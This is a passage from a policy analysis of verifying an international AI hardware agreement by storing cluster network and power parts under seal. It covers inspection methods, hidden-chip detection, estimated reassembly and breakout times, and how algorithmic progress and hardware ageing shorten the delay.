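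These results are less certain than they look. The team developed 393 attacks but confirmed only 7 per cent of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. It judged another 34 per cent successful based only on its own experience. The study is also 20 years old and predates the IAEA's newer seal, so 43 seconds is not a reliable figure for a depot built today. The study is still a good reason to have outside experts attack any proposed seal before a treaty relies on it.

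Better inspection would help as much as better seals. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 per cent of the attacks, and most of these changed how people fit and inspect the seal. Inspectors need to practise on tampered seals so they know what to look for. Using two different seals on a crate also helps, and the IAEA typically pairs COBRA seals with metal ones.

Johnston also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information from the moment it closes and erases that information when it detects tampering. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to restore the erased information, which is impossible. When Johnston (2001) reviewed existing seals in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*,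 few appeared to suit nuclear disarmament, so disarmament may need its own designs.

### Watching the depot

Cameras limit how long an intruder can work on a seal unseen. The IAEA's cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, which saves battery power and makes the images easier to review. Software picks out the images that show movement. Some cameras send images to the agency immediately, while others store them until an inspector visits.

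The agency uses longer intervals between pictures in storage areas, where people need a crane to move nuclear material. A depot for AI parts would need shorter intervals. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes has only about a 7 per cent chance of catching a 43-second attack on one seal. Attacking all 256 pallets of switches would take about three hours and appear in about 18 pictures. But one person can carry away a box of transceivers in less than a minute, so cameras near the transceivers should take a picture every few seconds.

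A government that controls the building could also try to falsify the images. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) concluded that seals and standard encryption do not protect monitoring data well enough, especially from electronic and physical attacks. The IAEA says its current cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection and sensors that detect tampering with the camera. The government could still cut the power or the data link, so the cameras need long-lasting batteries, and inspectors should respond to a lost signal as they would to a broken seal.

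### Routine visits and broken seals

On a routine visit, inspectors would check the seals, review the images, open a random sample of crates and test some of the parts. The earlier formula gives the longest safe interval between visits. Inspectors should also visit the data centre, preferably on the same day, so the owner can't move the same parts between the two sites.

Some seals will break by accident. If each seal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a year, a country with 20 clusters and 650 seals for each would have about 13 accidental breaks a year. The parties need a routine that deals with these quickly without excusing a real theft:

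1. The custodian stops all movement in the depot and saves the camera images.
2. The owner explains what happened, within a day or two.
3. Inspectors count the parts in the crate, test a sample and fit a new seal.
4. If parts are missing or the images have a gap, inspectors go to the data centre to look for the parts.

If the count is right and the images match the explanation, the inspectors can record an accident. They should also look for patterns. At the same accident rate, the chance of five or more breaks in a year at one cluster's depot would be about 1 in 1,800.

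A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret than a missing crate. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that, without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The agency did not say that Iran had diverted any material, so other governments had to decide for themselves how worried to be. An AI agreement could avoid some of this uncertainty by setting a deadline. If the owner had not admitted inspectors within ten days, for example, the other parties could respond as if the parts were missing.

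### Protecting commercial secrets

Inspections can expose information that owners have good reasons to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make a state less secure. Checking that parts are stored separately reveals less than many other ways of verifying an AI agreement, since inspectors do not have to see models, training data or code. But they could still learn how an owner designs its networks, who supplies it and how much hardware it has.

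Before storing its switches, the owner should give inspectors the wiring plan and then erase the switches' settings. Both sides could examine the test equipment beforehand to check that it does not copy data or install anything. In the data centre, cameras could point only at the network panels. Under New START, a host could drape a soft cover over an object to hide sensitive details, but could not put an object from an aircraft inside a container. An owner could likewise cover its compute trays as long as the network ports stayed visible.

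Serial numbers are sensitive too, because they can reveal what a company bought and when. The owner could keep the list private and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code calculated from the serial number and a random number. Inspectors could not work out the serial number from the code, but any change to the entry would change the code. On each visit, the owner would disclose the serial numbers and random numbers for the sampled crates, and inspectors would recalculate the codes to confirm that nobody had changed those entries.

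However, inspectors could not compare the hidden entries with factory records or notice that two owners had declared the same switch. A neutral body could hold the full list and make those comparisons. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A depot in an ordinary warehouse would expose much less sensitive information to inspectors than one on a military base.

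### Why undeclared parts are the hardest to rule out

Inspectors can visit a depot to confirm that a crate is there, but they would have to search the whole country to confirm that no other crates exist. A stored switch uses no power and gives off no heat, so inspectors can't use satellites or electricity records to find it.

If the owner installs hidden parts in declared racks, inspectors have a good chance of finding them. A secret facility whose accelerators and networking hardware were never separated is more dangerous, because its owner doesn't have to reassemble anything.

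Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that as violations require less hardware, the search for hidden chips fails first. The table gives their assessment by facility size, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. It assumes that nobody tries to hide the facility.

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Chance of detection |
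|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | Very low |

The 10,000 figure is based on a single public study that used software to examine satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government could also make a facility harder to find by deliberately hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Even 10,000 is about five times as many accelerators as DeepSeek used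 to train V3.

Ownership records help find AI chips but don't account for all of them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 15 clusters of 65,536 accelerators.

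*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, and suggests that searches may work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock cannot grow, and they need to search only for chips missing from the first declarations. Transceivers are much harder to track, so a separation agreement should put more effort into accounting for accelerators than into searching for spare network parts.

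Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a site that satellites miss. If 50 people know about a hidden facility and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 64 per cent. But smaller facilities need fewer staff, and if only five people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

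## Estimating the time needed to put a cluster back together

A violator that has the parts, whether from the depot or the market, still has to get them working. If the parts are nearby, a large cluster could probably train again in about three weeks, and a well-prepared government might need only one week. Reassembly would take months only if replacements were scarce. Nobody appears to have timed the restoration of a separated cluster, so these estimates are inferred from how long operators take to start new clusters.

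### The order of the work

| Step | What crews do | When they can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open or seize the depot | At once |
| Transport | Load the crates and drive or fly them to the site | When the first crates are out |
| Insertion | Put switches in racks and transceivers in ports | When the first load arrives |
| Cabling | Plug in the fibres and check them against the wiring plan | As each transceiver goes in |
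| Power-up | Start the switches and load their settings | When one section is complete |
| Fault-finding | Clean, reseat or replace bad links | When data flows over the links |
| Tuning | Run the whole network at full speed | When most links work |
| First stable run | Train without constant interruptions | When enough servers pass their tests |

Much of this can happen in parallel. Technicians can fill the first racks while lorries bring the last crates, and engineers can test one section of the network while others install the next. The total time depends mainly on insertion and fault-finding because they involve hundreds of thousands of parts.

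Loading settings is quick by comparison, even if the owner erased them before storage. NVIDIA offers a tool that installs firmware across a whole cluster, including on the transceivers. Servers that kept running inference during the separation need little attention. Finally, operators have to increase the load gradually, which probably adds hours rather than days. Araujo and colleagues explain that a large training job that starts too fast can destabilise the power grid.

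### How fast companies have started new clusters

The fastest well-known example is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis. NVIDIA (2024) reports that constructing the building and installing its 100,000 accelerators took 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 122 days match the four months Finke cites for the fastest frontier facility. If the 19 days came at the end, the other 103 went into the building, power and cooling, which a separated cluster already has.

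The 19 days are a better but imperfect guide to reassembly time. They include installing the servers, which separation leaves in place. But NVIDIA doesn't say how many accelerators were training on day 19, and Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, write that Colossus took four months to reach full capacity. xAI also had new parts and the manufacturer's help, which a government under sanctions might lack. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a supercomputer normally takes a year to get working after delivery, though he said this while praising a large customer.

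xAI took about 92 days to add its next 100,000 accelerators, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. The cloud company CoreWeave says it can offer new chips to customers as little as two weeks after receiving them, as quoted in CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. That is a best case, and CoreWeave gives no cluster size.

In its data on build times, Epoch AI assumes that a typical project takes 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, including fitting out the interior. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of accelerators takes about half a year and constructing a data centre takes one to two years. Reassembling a separated cluster requires neither, so it should be much faster than even a hurried construction project.

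### The labour of inserting the parts

The idealised cluster of 65,536 accelerators has up to 393,216 transceivers. If inserting one and plugging in its fibre takes 2 minutes, installing them all would take up to 13,107 person-hours, or 3.3 days for 500 technicians working eight hours a day.

The 2 minutes are an assumption, and none of the operators' accounts gives a measured time. According to an NVIDIA manual, technicians working on the laser modules in the company's co-packaged switches should examine the fibre ends through a scope, save a report, clean the connector with a special tool and repeat the cleaning if necessary. A similar procedure could easily take 5 or 10 minutes per transceiver. A crew in a hurry might skip the inspection and accept more faults later.

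| Time per transceiver | Person-hours | 100 technicians, 8-hour days | 500 technicians, 8-hour days | 1,500 technicians in three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6,554 | 8.2 days | 1.6 days | 0.5 days |
| 2 minutes | 13,107 | 16.4 days | 3.3 days | 1.1 days |
| 5 minutes | 32,768 | 41 days | 8.2 days | 2.7 days |
| 10 minutes | 65,536 | 82 days | 16.4 days | 5.5 days |

The size of the workforce therefore matters as much as the time per part. CommScope's *Driving Faster Deployments in AI Data Centers* mentions shortages of trained labour, but a government could draft technicians from telecoms companies.

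Switches add less work. If two people need half an hour to mount and connect each of the 5,120 switches, the work takes another 5,120 person-hours, or 1.3 days for 500 technicians. The number of transceivers depends on the network design. Araujo and colleagues calculate that a two-tier network needs two-thirds as many transceivers, which would cut the 3.3 days to 2.2.

A violator that has hidden spare switches can do much of the work in advance. ICT Today (2026) describes building, cabling and testing a network cabinet off-site, then rolling it into place and connecting the main cables. For these cables, CommScope sells connectors that join 96 fibres at once, which it says cuts the number of insertions by a factor of 12. Installing the prepared cabinets might take a day or two, and nothing unusual would happen at the data centre until they arrived.

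### Finding and fixing the faults

Khashab and colleagues write that the network may be the hardest part of a new cluster to get running. The optical cables are fragile, and dust on a connector can make a link fail or repeatedly switch on and off ("flapping"). Removing and reinserting every transceiver creates hundreds of thousands of opportunities for dust to get in.

*From bare metal to a 70B model* is the most detailed account of this stage. It describes how the AI company Imbue set up 4,088 accelerators in 511 servers. The top tier of the network was wired so badly that the cluster had eight separate networks instead of one. After engineers rewired it, they faced some 1,800 alerts from ports that produced errors or repeatedly lost and regained their connection. Many of these faults appeared only under load, so Imbue wrote a program to send as much data as possible through every port,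 then disabled or repaired the ports that failed.

Imbue's network had about 10,000 links. At the same rate of alerts per link, the idealised cluster's 196,608 links would produce about 35,000 alerts. If each took half an hour to resolve, 500 technicians would need 4.4 eight-hour days. The work could take less time, because one bad link can cause several alerts, and the owner of a restored cluster has a wiring plan that once worked.

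Other operators describe similar problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports that both of the team's clusters needed a period of testing, which revealed poorly seated cables and servers ordered incorrectly in the software. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports that engineers could fix many network errors by restarting a port, or by cleaning or replacing a transceiver, but that finding the faulty part in a large cluster was tedious.

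A violator doesn't have to fix everything before training starts. When Khashab and colleagues disabled 10 per cent of the links between switches in a test cluster, bandwidth fell by only 11 per cent. Imbue, however, found that its network could no longer reliably route around failures once about 10 per cent of it had problems. This may be because Imbue's links dropped out unpredictably, whereas Khashab's team had switched theirs off. Araujo and colleagues report that a job on 75,000 accelerators started without a list of the broken links and routed around them within a couple of minutes.

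Faults are harder to tolerate in the links between servers and their first switches. Before a large job, Araujo's team checks that all the network ports work on every participating server. If a network card's transceiver fails during training, the job can crash. A violator could leave out the servers with bad links and train on the rest.

Stable training also requires healthy servers. Imbue's longest test took 12 to 24 hours to reveal some problems, and its rule of thumb is that 3 per cent of machines with the newest hardware break every week. In a cluster of 16,384 servers, that would be almost 500 a week. Imbue also says that a small group of bad machines causes most of the trouble, so a cluster that ran well before separation should have fewer problems.

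Practice greatly reduces the time needed. Principled Technologies' *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (2026), which promotes Dell's installation service, describes a test in which engineers took 53 hours to set up a cluster of 16 accelerators for the first time. Racking and cabling took only three of those hours, while validation and fixing faults took more than 11. A Dell technician's work took about eight hours, though Dell had assembled and configured the rack beforehand. The novices spent 25 hours on planning and preparation, which a violator could finish before breaking any rule.

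### Parts seized from a nearby depot

These figures lead to the following estimates for the idealised cluster, in days.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize and move the parts | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Install the switches and transceivers | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Find faults after the last part is in | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Test at full scale and start a stable run | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **6** | **20** | **49** |

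The low estimate assumes 1,500 rehearsed technicians working in three shifts, who need 2 minutes per transceiver and test each section as they finish it. The middle estimate assumes 500 technicians working eight-hour days, 5 minutes per transceiver and Imbue's rate of alerts. The high estimate assumes 10 minutes per transceiver and fault-finding that takes four times as long, perhaps because records are missing or the manufacturer refuses to help.

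The middle estimate is close to the 19 days that xAI needed, although the two cover somewhat different work. Reassembling a cluster of this size would therefore most likely take weeks, but a designer can't rule out days. It would take several months instead of 20 days only if technicians were scarce or the parts were seriously damaged.

Smaller clusters take much less time to reassemble. The Beam model's pretraining used 6,144 accelerators, which would need about 37,000 transceivers and 480 switches. Fifty technicians could install them in a little over four days at 2 minutes per transceiver, and the cluster might be training after eight days.

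### Parts abroad that a violator has to replace

If a host country refuses to return the parts, the violator has to buy or seize replacements. The earlier market estimates suggest this would take between two weeks and two months for transceivers, and switches could take longer. We assume that collecting everything takes 14 days in the low estimate, 30 in the middle one and 180 in the high one, where the government can't divert finished switches and has to wait for a factory to make them.

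Adding the same installation and testing times gives 19, 48 and 225 days. These totals assume that crews wait for the last delivery before they start installing. If they install each batch as it arrives, the middle estimate falls to about 40 days. Fault-finding could take longer if the new switches are a different model, because the old settings and wiring plan might not suit them.

Storage abroad therefore adds about four weeks to the middle estimate, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the market. Reassembly takes many months only if switches or transceivers are scarce even for a government willing to seize them.

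### Power equipment removed

Estimated times vary most for power equipment. The small power supplies that slide into racks are quick to restore if they are stored nearby. The idealised cluster would need about 43,700 of them in 911 GB200 racks, and 500 technicians could insert them in a few hours at 2 minutes per unit.

The servers would take longer, because they would have been off throughout the halt. About 10 per cent of Imbue's new servers failed to boot, and around a quarter needed their internal cables reseated. If a third of the 16,384 servers needed four hours of work each, 500 technicians would take about five and a half days. With transport and tests, reassembly would take roughly 5 to 37 days, with a middle estimate of 12.

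If a host withholds large transformers, a violator could wait three years or more for new ones, given manufacturers' order backlogs. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites a US average of four years for new sites to get power, though a separated site would already have its grid connection.

A determined government could bring in portable gas generators instead of waiting. Lockwood notes that Colossus drew much of its power from such generators on site. xAI built the whole facility in 122 days, so four months is a reasonable middle estimate for restoring power this way. A separated site needs less work, but generators may be harder to find and the site may have no gas pipeline.

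The government could also move the accelerators to another building. The 911 racks need about 110 megawatts and liquid cooling, so it would probably have to clear out an existing data centre. If dismantling and moving the racks took two weeks, and restarting them took as long as at Colossus, the cluster would be training after about five weeks. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing hundreds of racks leaving a declared site, but could not stop the move. Removing transformers causes a delay of many months only if the violator has neither generators nor a suitable building.

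### Adding training time

Each breakout time in the table is the middle estimate plus training time, assuming the violator could not finish sooner by training without the missing parts.

| Case | Reassembly: low, middle, high | Breakout with 3 months of training left | Breakout with 2 weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parts seized nearby | 6 days, 20 days, 7 weeks | 3.7 months | 5 weeks |
| Network parts replaced from the market | 19 days, 7 weeks, 7 months | 4.6 months | 9 weeks |
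| Power supplies seized nearby | 5 days, 12 days, 5 weeks | 3.4 months | 4 weeks |
| Large transformers withheld | 5 weeks, 4 months, 3 years or more | 7 months | 4.5 months |

The earlier example of an open withdrawal needed a breakout time of three and a half months. If the violator still has a full training run to complete, storing network parts in a nearby depot provides just enough time. However, if reassembly takes only six days, the low estimate, the total falls short at 3.2 months. With two weeks of training left, only withholding large transformers provides enough time, and that also fails if the violator can move its accelerators. For the cluster of 6,144 accelerators, eight days of reassembly plus the 22 days that Beam's pretraining took comes to about a month.

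A treaty should be based on the low estimates, because the parties most likely to break it are also the most likely to prepare. Inspectors could reduce the guesswork by timing the restoration of one group of 1,024 accelerators. At 2 minutes per transceiver, 25 technicians could insert the group's 6,144 transceivers in about a day. The custodian's technicians should do this work so that the owner's crews don't get the practice.

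## Keeping the delay as stored hardware ages

These breakout times assume the hardware and training methods available when an agreement begins. Over time, newer accelerators would make the stored hardware a smaller share of the world's computing power, while better algorithms would let it train a more capable model. These trends don't cancel out, because the first affects who would win a race and the second affects whether anyone can reach the forbidden result. The calculations below are inferences from published growth rates.

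### How fast an old stock loses its share

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity has grown at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year. If world capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, then

share after t years = initial share ÷ 2.5ᵗ

A stock that starts with 10 per cent of world capacity would have 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two.

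That decline depends on factories increasing output each year. If output stayed at its present level, the stock's share would fall to about 35 per cent of its initial level after two years. If an agreement stopped production, the share would fall only through wear.

### How better algorithms shorten the breakout time

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. If that amount falls 3-fold a year, a training run that takes three months today would take one month on the same hardware after a year, and ten days after two years.

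In the earlier example of an open withdrawal, other parties needed a breakout time of 3.5 months. Storing network parts nearby provided 3.7 months, including 20 days of reassembly. With 3-fold annual progress, that total falls to about 1.7 months after one year and one month after two. The delay would therefore become too short within the first year, even if the custodian did everything right.

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6-fold, but its results range from no progress to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, including the later stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

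MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its high estimate of 60-fold a year on models that matched a capability level using less computation than any earlier model. Such models can learn from the outputs of stronger ones, so that rate is probably too high for a violator trying to surpass every existing model.

The last column of the table shows when one rack of 72 accelerators could train what a cluster of 1,820 such racks can train at the start.

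| Yearly fall in computation needed | Value of the same stock after 2 years | After 5 years | One rack matches the original cluster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 times | 32 times | 10.8 years |
| 3-fold | 9 times | 243 times | 6.8 years |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 7,776 times | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 100,000 times | 3.3 years |

Once a single rack is enough, removing the network between racks no longer prevents the forbidden run.

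Falling prices are a poor substitute for these estimates, because the price of having a model perform a task also drops when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Cheaper new chips do not improve an accelerator already in place. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the software's contribution by tracking the prices of models that anyone can run, where competition is stronger, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If the price of a task fell 10-fold in a year, at most 6.7-fold could come from other causes, and that figure would still apply only to running models, not to training them.

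### Whether progress would continue during a halt

Algorithmic progress might slow if training runs stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper extrapolates from these tiny experiments to runs 100,000 times larger.

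*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if all progress worked this way, capabilities would eventually stagnate without more computing power. It also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. During a halt, they might look for methods that work at a fixed size instead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where an ageing stock would be. A designer therefore can't count on a slowdown.

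AI systems could also do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra hardware or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast AI systems become more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Separation leaves in place the inference capacity that AI researchers would run on. However, it would create shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which the model leaves out, so 49 per cent is probably too high for a country that has separated its hardware.

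*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. This monitoring would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

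### How long the hardware lasts in use

Accelerators fail too slowly to offset even modest algorithmic progress. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from the American research cluster Delta, where staff replaced 0.36 per cent of A100 accelerators a year and 0.82 per cent of H100s. The H100 rate comes from only two replacements, so the true rate could be several times higher. A more widely quoted figure, 9 per cent a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, but it counts interruptions to the job, many of which can be fixed by a restart.

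The most pessimistic estimate, a loss of 30 per cent a year, comes from the economic model *GATE* (2025). It is based on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose accelerators lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. But *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) describes three rounds of rework on the accelerators' mechanical assembly and circuit boards, so some of the failures probably came from faults specific to Titan.

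In the Titan data that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, about 22 per cent of 19,319 accelerators had one of two main types of failure. At a failure rate of 30 per cent a year, about nine in ten would have failed within seven years. The 2.8-year average may therefore cover only the accelerators that failed. Even if a stock lost 30 per cent of its accelerators each year, 3-fold annual algorithmic progress would give the rest more than four times the original stock's effective compute after two years.

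The failure rate is higher when other hardware is counted. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing the vendor's help. An agreement that stopped all production, including that of spare parts, would gradually reduce permitted inference as well.

Network parts last well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, 0.057 per cent of the links between network cards and their first switches fail each month, as do 0.051 per cent of those switches. At these rates, the idealised cluster of 65,536 accelerators would lose about 37 links and one switch a month. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that optical transceivers fail more often than copper cables.

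Power equipment lasts longest. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) assumes that the equipment supplying power to a French supercomputer lasts 25 years and that the cooling system lasts 20. Transformers in storage could outlast several generations of accelerators.

### What happens in storage

These failure rates describe equipment in use. No comparable figures appear to exist for switches or transceivers that have spent years in a warehouse. Storage avoids the heat of normal operation, but damp air can corrode contacts, static electricity can damage chips and lasers during handling, and some capacitors deteriorate without power. A custodian can reduce these risks with antistatic packaging, drying agents and a steady temperature, and can test a random sample every year.

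Storage damage would have to be severe to add much delay. If 2 per cent of the idealised cluster's 393,216 transceivers failed, the owner would need about 7,900 replacements, and manufacturers ship millions a month. Disputes are a bigger concern, because an owner that gets back broken switches may suspect sabotage. The agreement should state what failure rate is normal and who pays for replacements.

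Software support can also end while hardware still works. Zeoli notes that CUDA 13.0, a version of the software that programs use to run on Nvidia's chips, dropped support for the V100's generation in 2025, eight years after its launch. Owners can keep using older versions of CUDA, but an old switch may not work with newer network cards. The parties could ask manufacturers to leave copies of the firmware and a counted supply of spares with the custodian.

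Staff lose their skills faster than switches wear out. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators whose longest uninterrupted job grew from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, as the operators' system came to handle more kinds of fault. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by tackling recurring faults. In a cluster of 16,384 servers, that would reduce failures from 328 a day to 16.

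After five years without running a large cluster, a team would have to relearn much of the work. But technicians would keep some skills by running inference, and a government planning a breach could secretly train a team, so relearning time shouldn't count toward the delay under the agreement.

### Accounting lifetimes and useful lifetimes

Companies spread the cost of accelerators over five or six years in their accounts, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks this is too long, and *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites his estimate that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper, in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), is not convinced that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

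This dispute is about how long an accelerator earns enough to justify its price. Rajgopal points out that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong. For an arms controller, it matters more that an accelerator with no book value can still do forbidden work.

Accelerators have long working lives. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud service retired its last P100s nine years after their launch and that Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight years, though the chips still worked. The French supercomputer centre uses its accelerators intensively for five or six years, then for several more years in lighter work.

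Used accelerators also become very cheap. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system of 128 second-hand V100s that can serve a 70-billion-parameter model. The system cost $32,000, and by March 2026 a single V100 cost $60. Serving a model takes far less computing than training one, but algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed for training. An agreement should therefore assume that accelerators remain usable for at least ten years.

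### What the parties should review

The parties could set the time between reviews by deciding how much the value of the same hardware may grow before they revise the rules:

review interval = ln(growth they will accept) ÷ ln(yearly algorithmic progress)

If they will accept a doubling, they need a review every seven or eight months at 3-fold progress and every three or four months at 10-fold. Reviews should also cover the growth of computing power, which shrinks the response window in Gan's model.

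| What to review | Why it changes | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that may stay connected | Each can train a more capable model | Lower the limit as training needs fall |
| Speed of the remaining links | Low-communication training improves | Test the limit against the best known method |
| Kinds of parts in storage | New network designs use different parts | Add new kinds before owners install them |
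| Replacements for failed parts | Newer parts are faster | Allow no more total bandwidth, and destroy the old part |
| New accelerators | Each does more work | Limit total computing power, not the number of units |

The last rule matters because newer accelerators are much faster. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per accelerator in leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, an owner that replaced every accelerator one for one after five years would have about ten times its original capacity.

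Retiring hardware is a very expensive way to offset algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to retire two-thirds of their remaining capacity every year, leaving 11 per cent after two years. They would also lose most of their capacity for inference. Restricting research costs much less if inspectors can verify it. Making reassembly take longer could compensate for shorter training times only up to a point, because a violator can buy replacement network parts on the market.

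A review also needs a default outcome, because a party that benefits from outdated limits could otherwise block every change. The limits could tighten automatically by a fixed amount unless all parties agreed that progress had slowed. Owners would then sometimes give up more capacity than necessary, but the agreement would not weaken whenever talks stalled.

The parties could allow new production only to replace worn-out accelerators. They should be stricter about new factories and chipmaking equipment, which could supply a country for many years after it left the agreement.

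### Whether to destroy old accelerators or keep them

Keeping accelerators usable makes an agreement easier to join, because governments can reverse their decision if the danger passes and respond if an outsider starts to catch up. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that older accelerators can keep their value when owners move them to less demanding tasks.

Destroying hardware also affects countries unequally. If the United States and China each destroyed half their accelerators, their shares would stay the same, but the country with better access to advanced factories could rebuild sooner after the agreement ended.

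The case for destroying old accelerators gets stronger each year as algorithms improve and the hardware loses its commercial value. Used A100s sold for about $1,900 in March 2026. Buying 100,000 to destroy them would cost about $190 million at that price, though such a large purchase would push the price up. Destruction would leave inspectors with fewer accelerators to watch, and a collapse of the agreement would release less training capacity. It would also remove the old accelerators that make locks on new ones ineffective.

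The parties could start by destroying, under inspection, accelerators that their owners no longer need for inference, instead of allowing resale. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that authorities either monitor or dismantle any hidden capacity they find. Dismantling seems better, because an owner that hid accelerators once may do so again.

The parties could keep the accelerators that serve users for the first year or two while they test whether they can verify limits on research. If they can't, and algorithms continue to improve several-fold a year, the parties should begin destroying working accelerators too, before training becomes too fast for anyone to respond.
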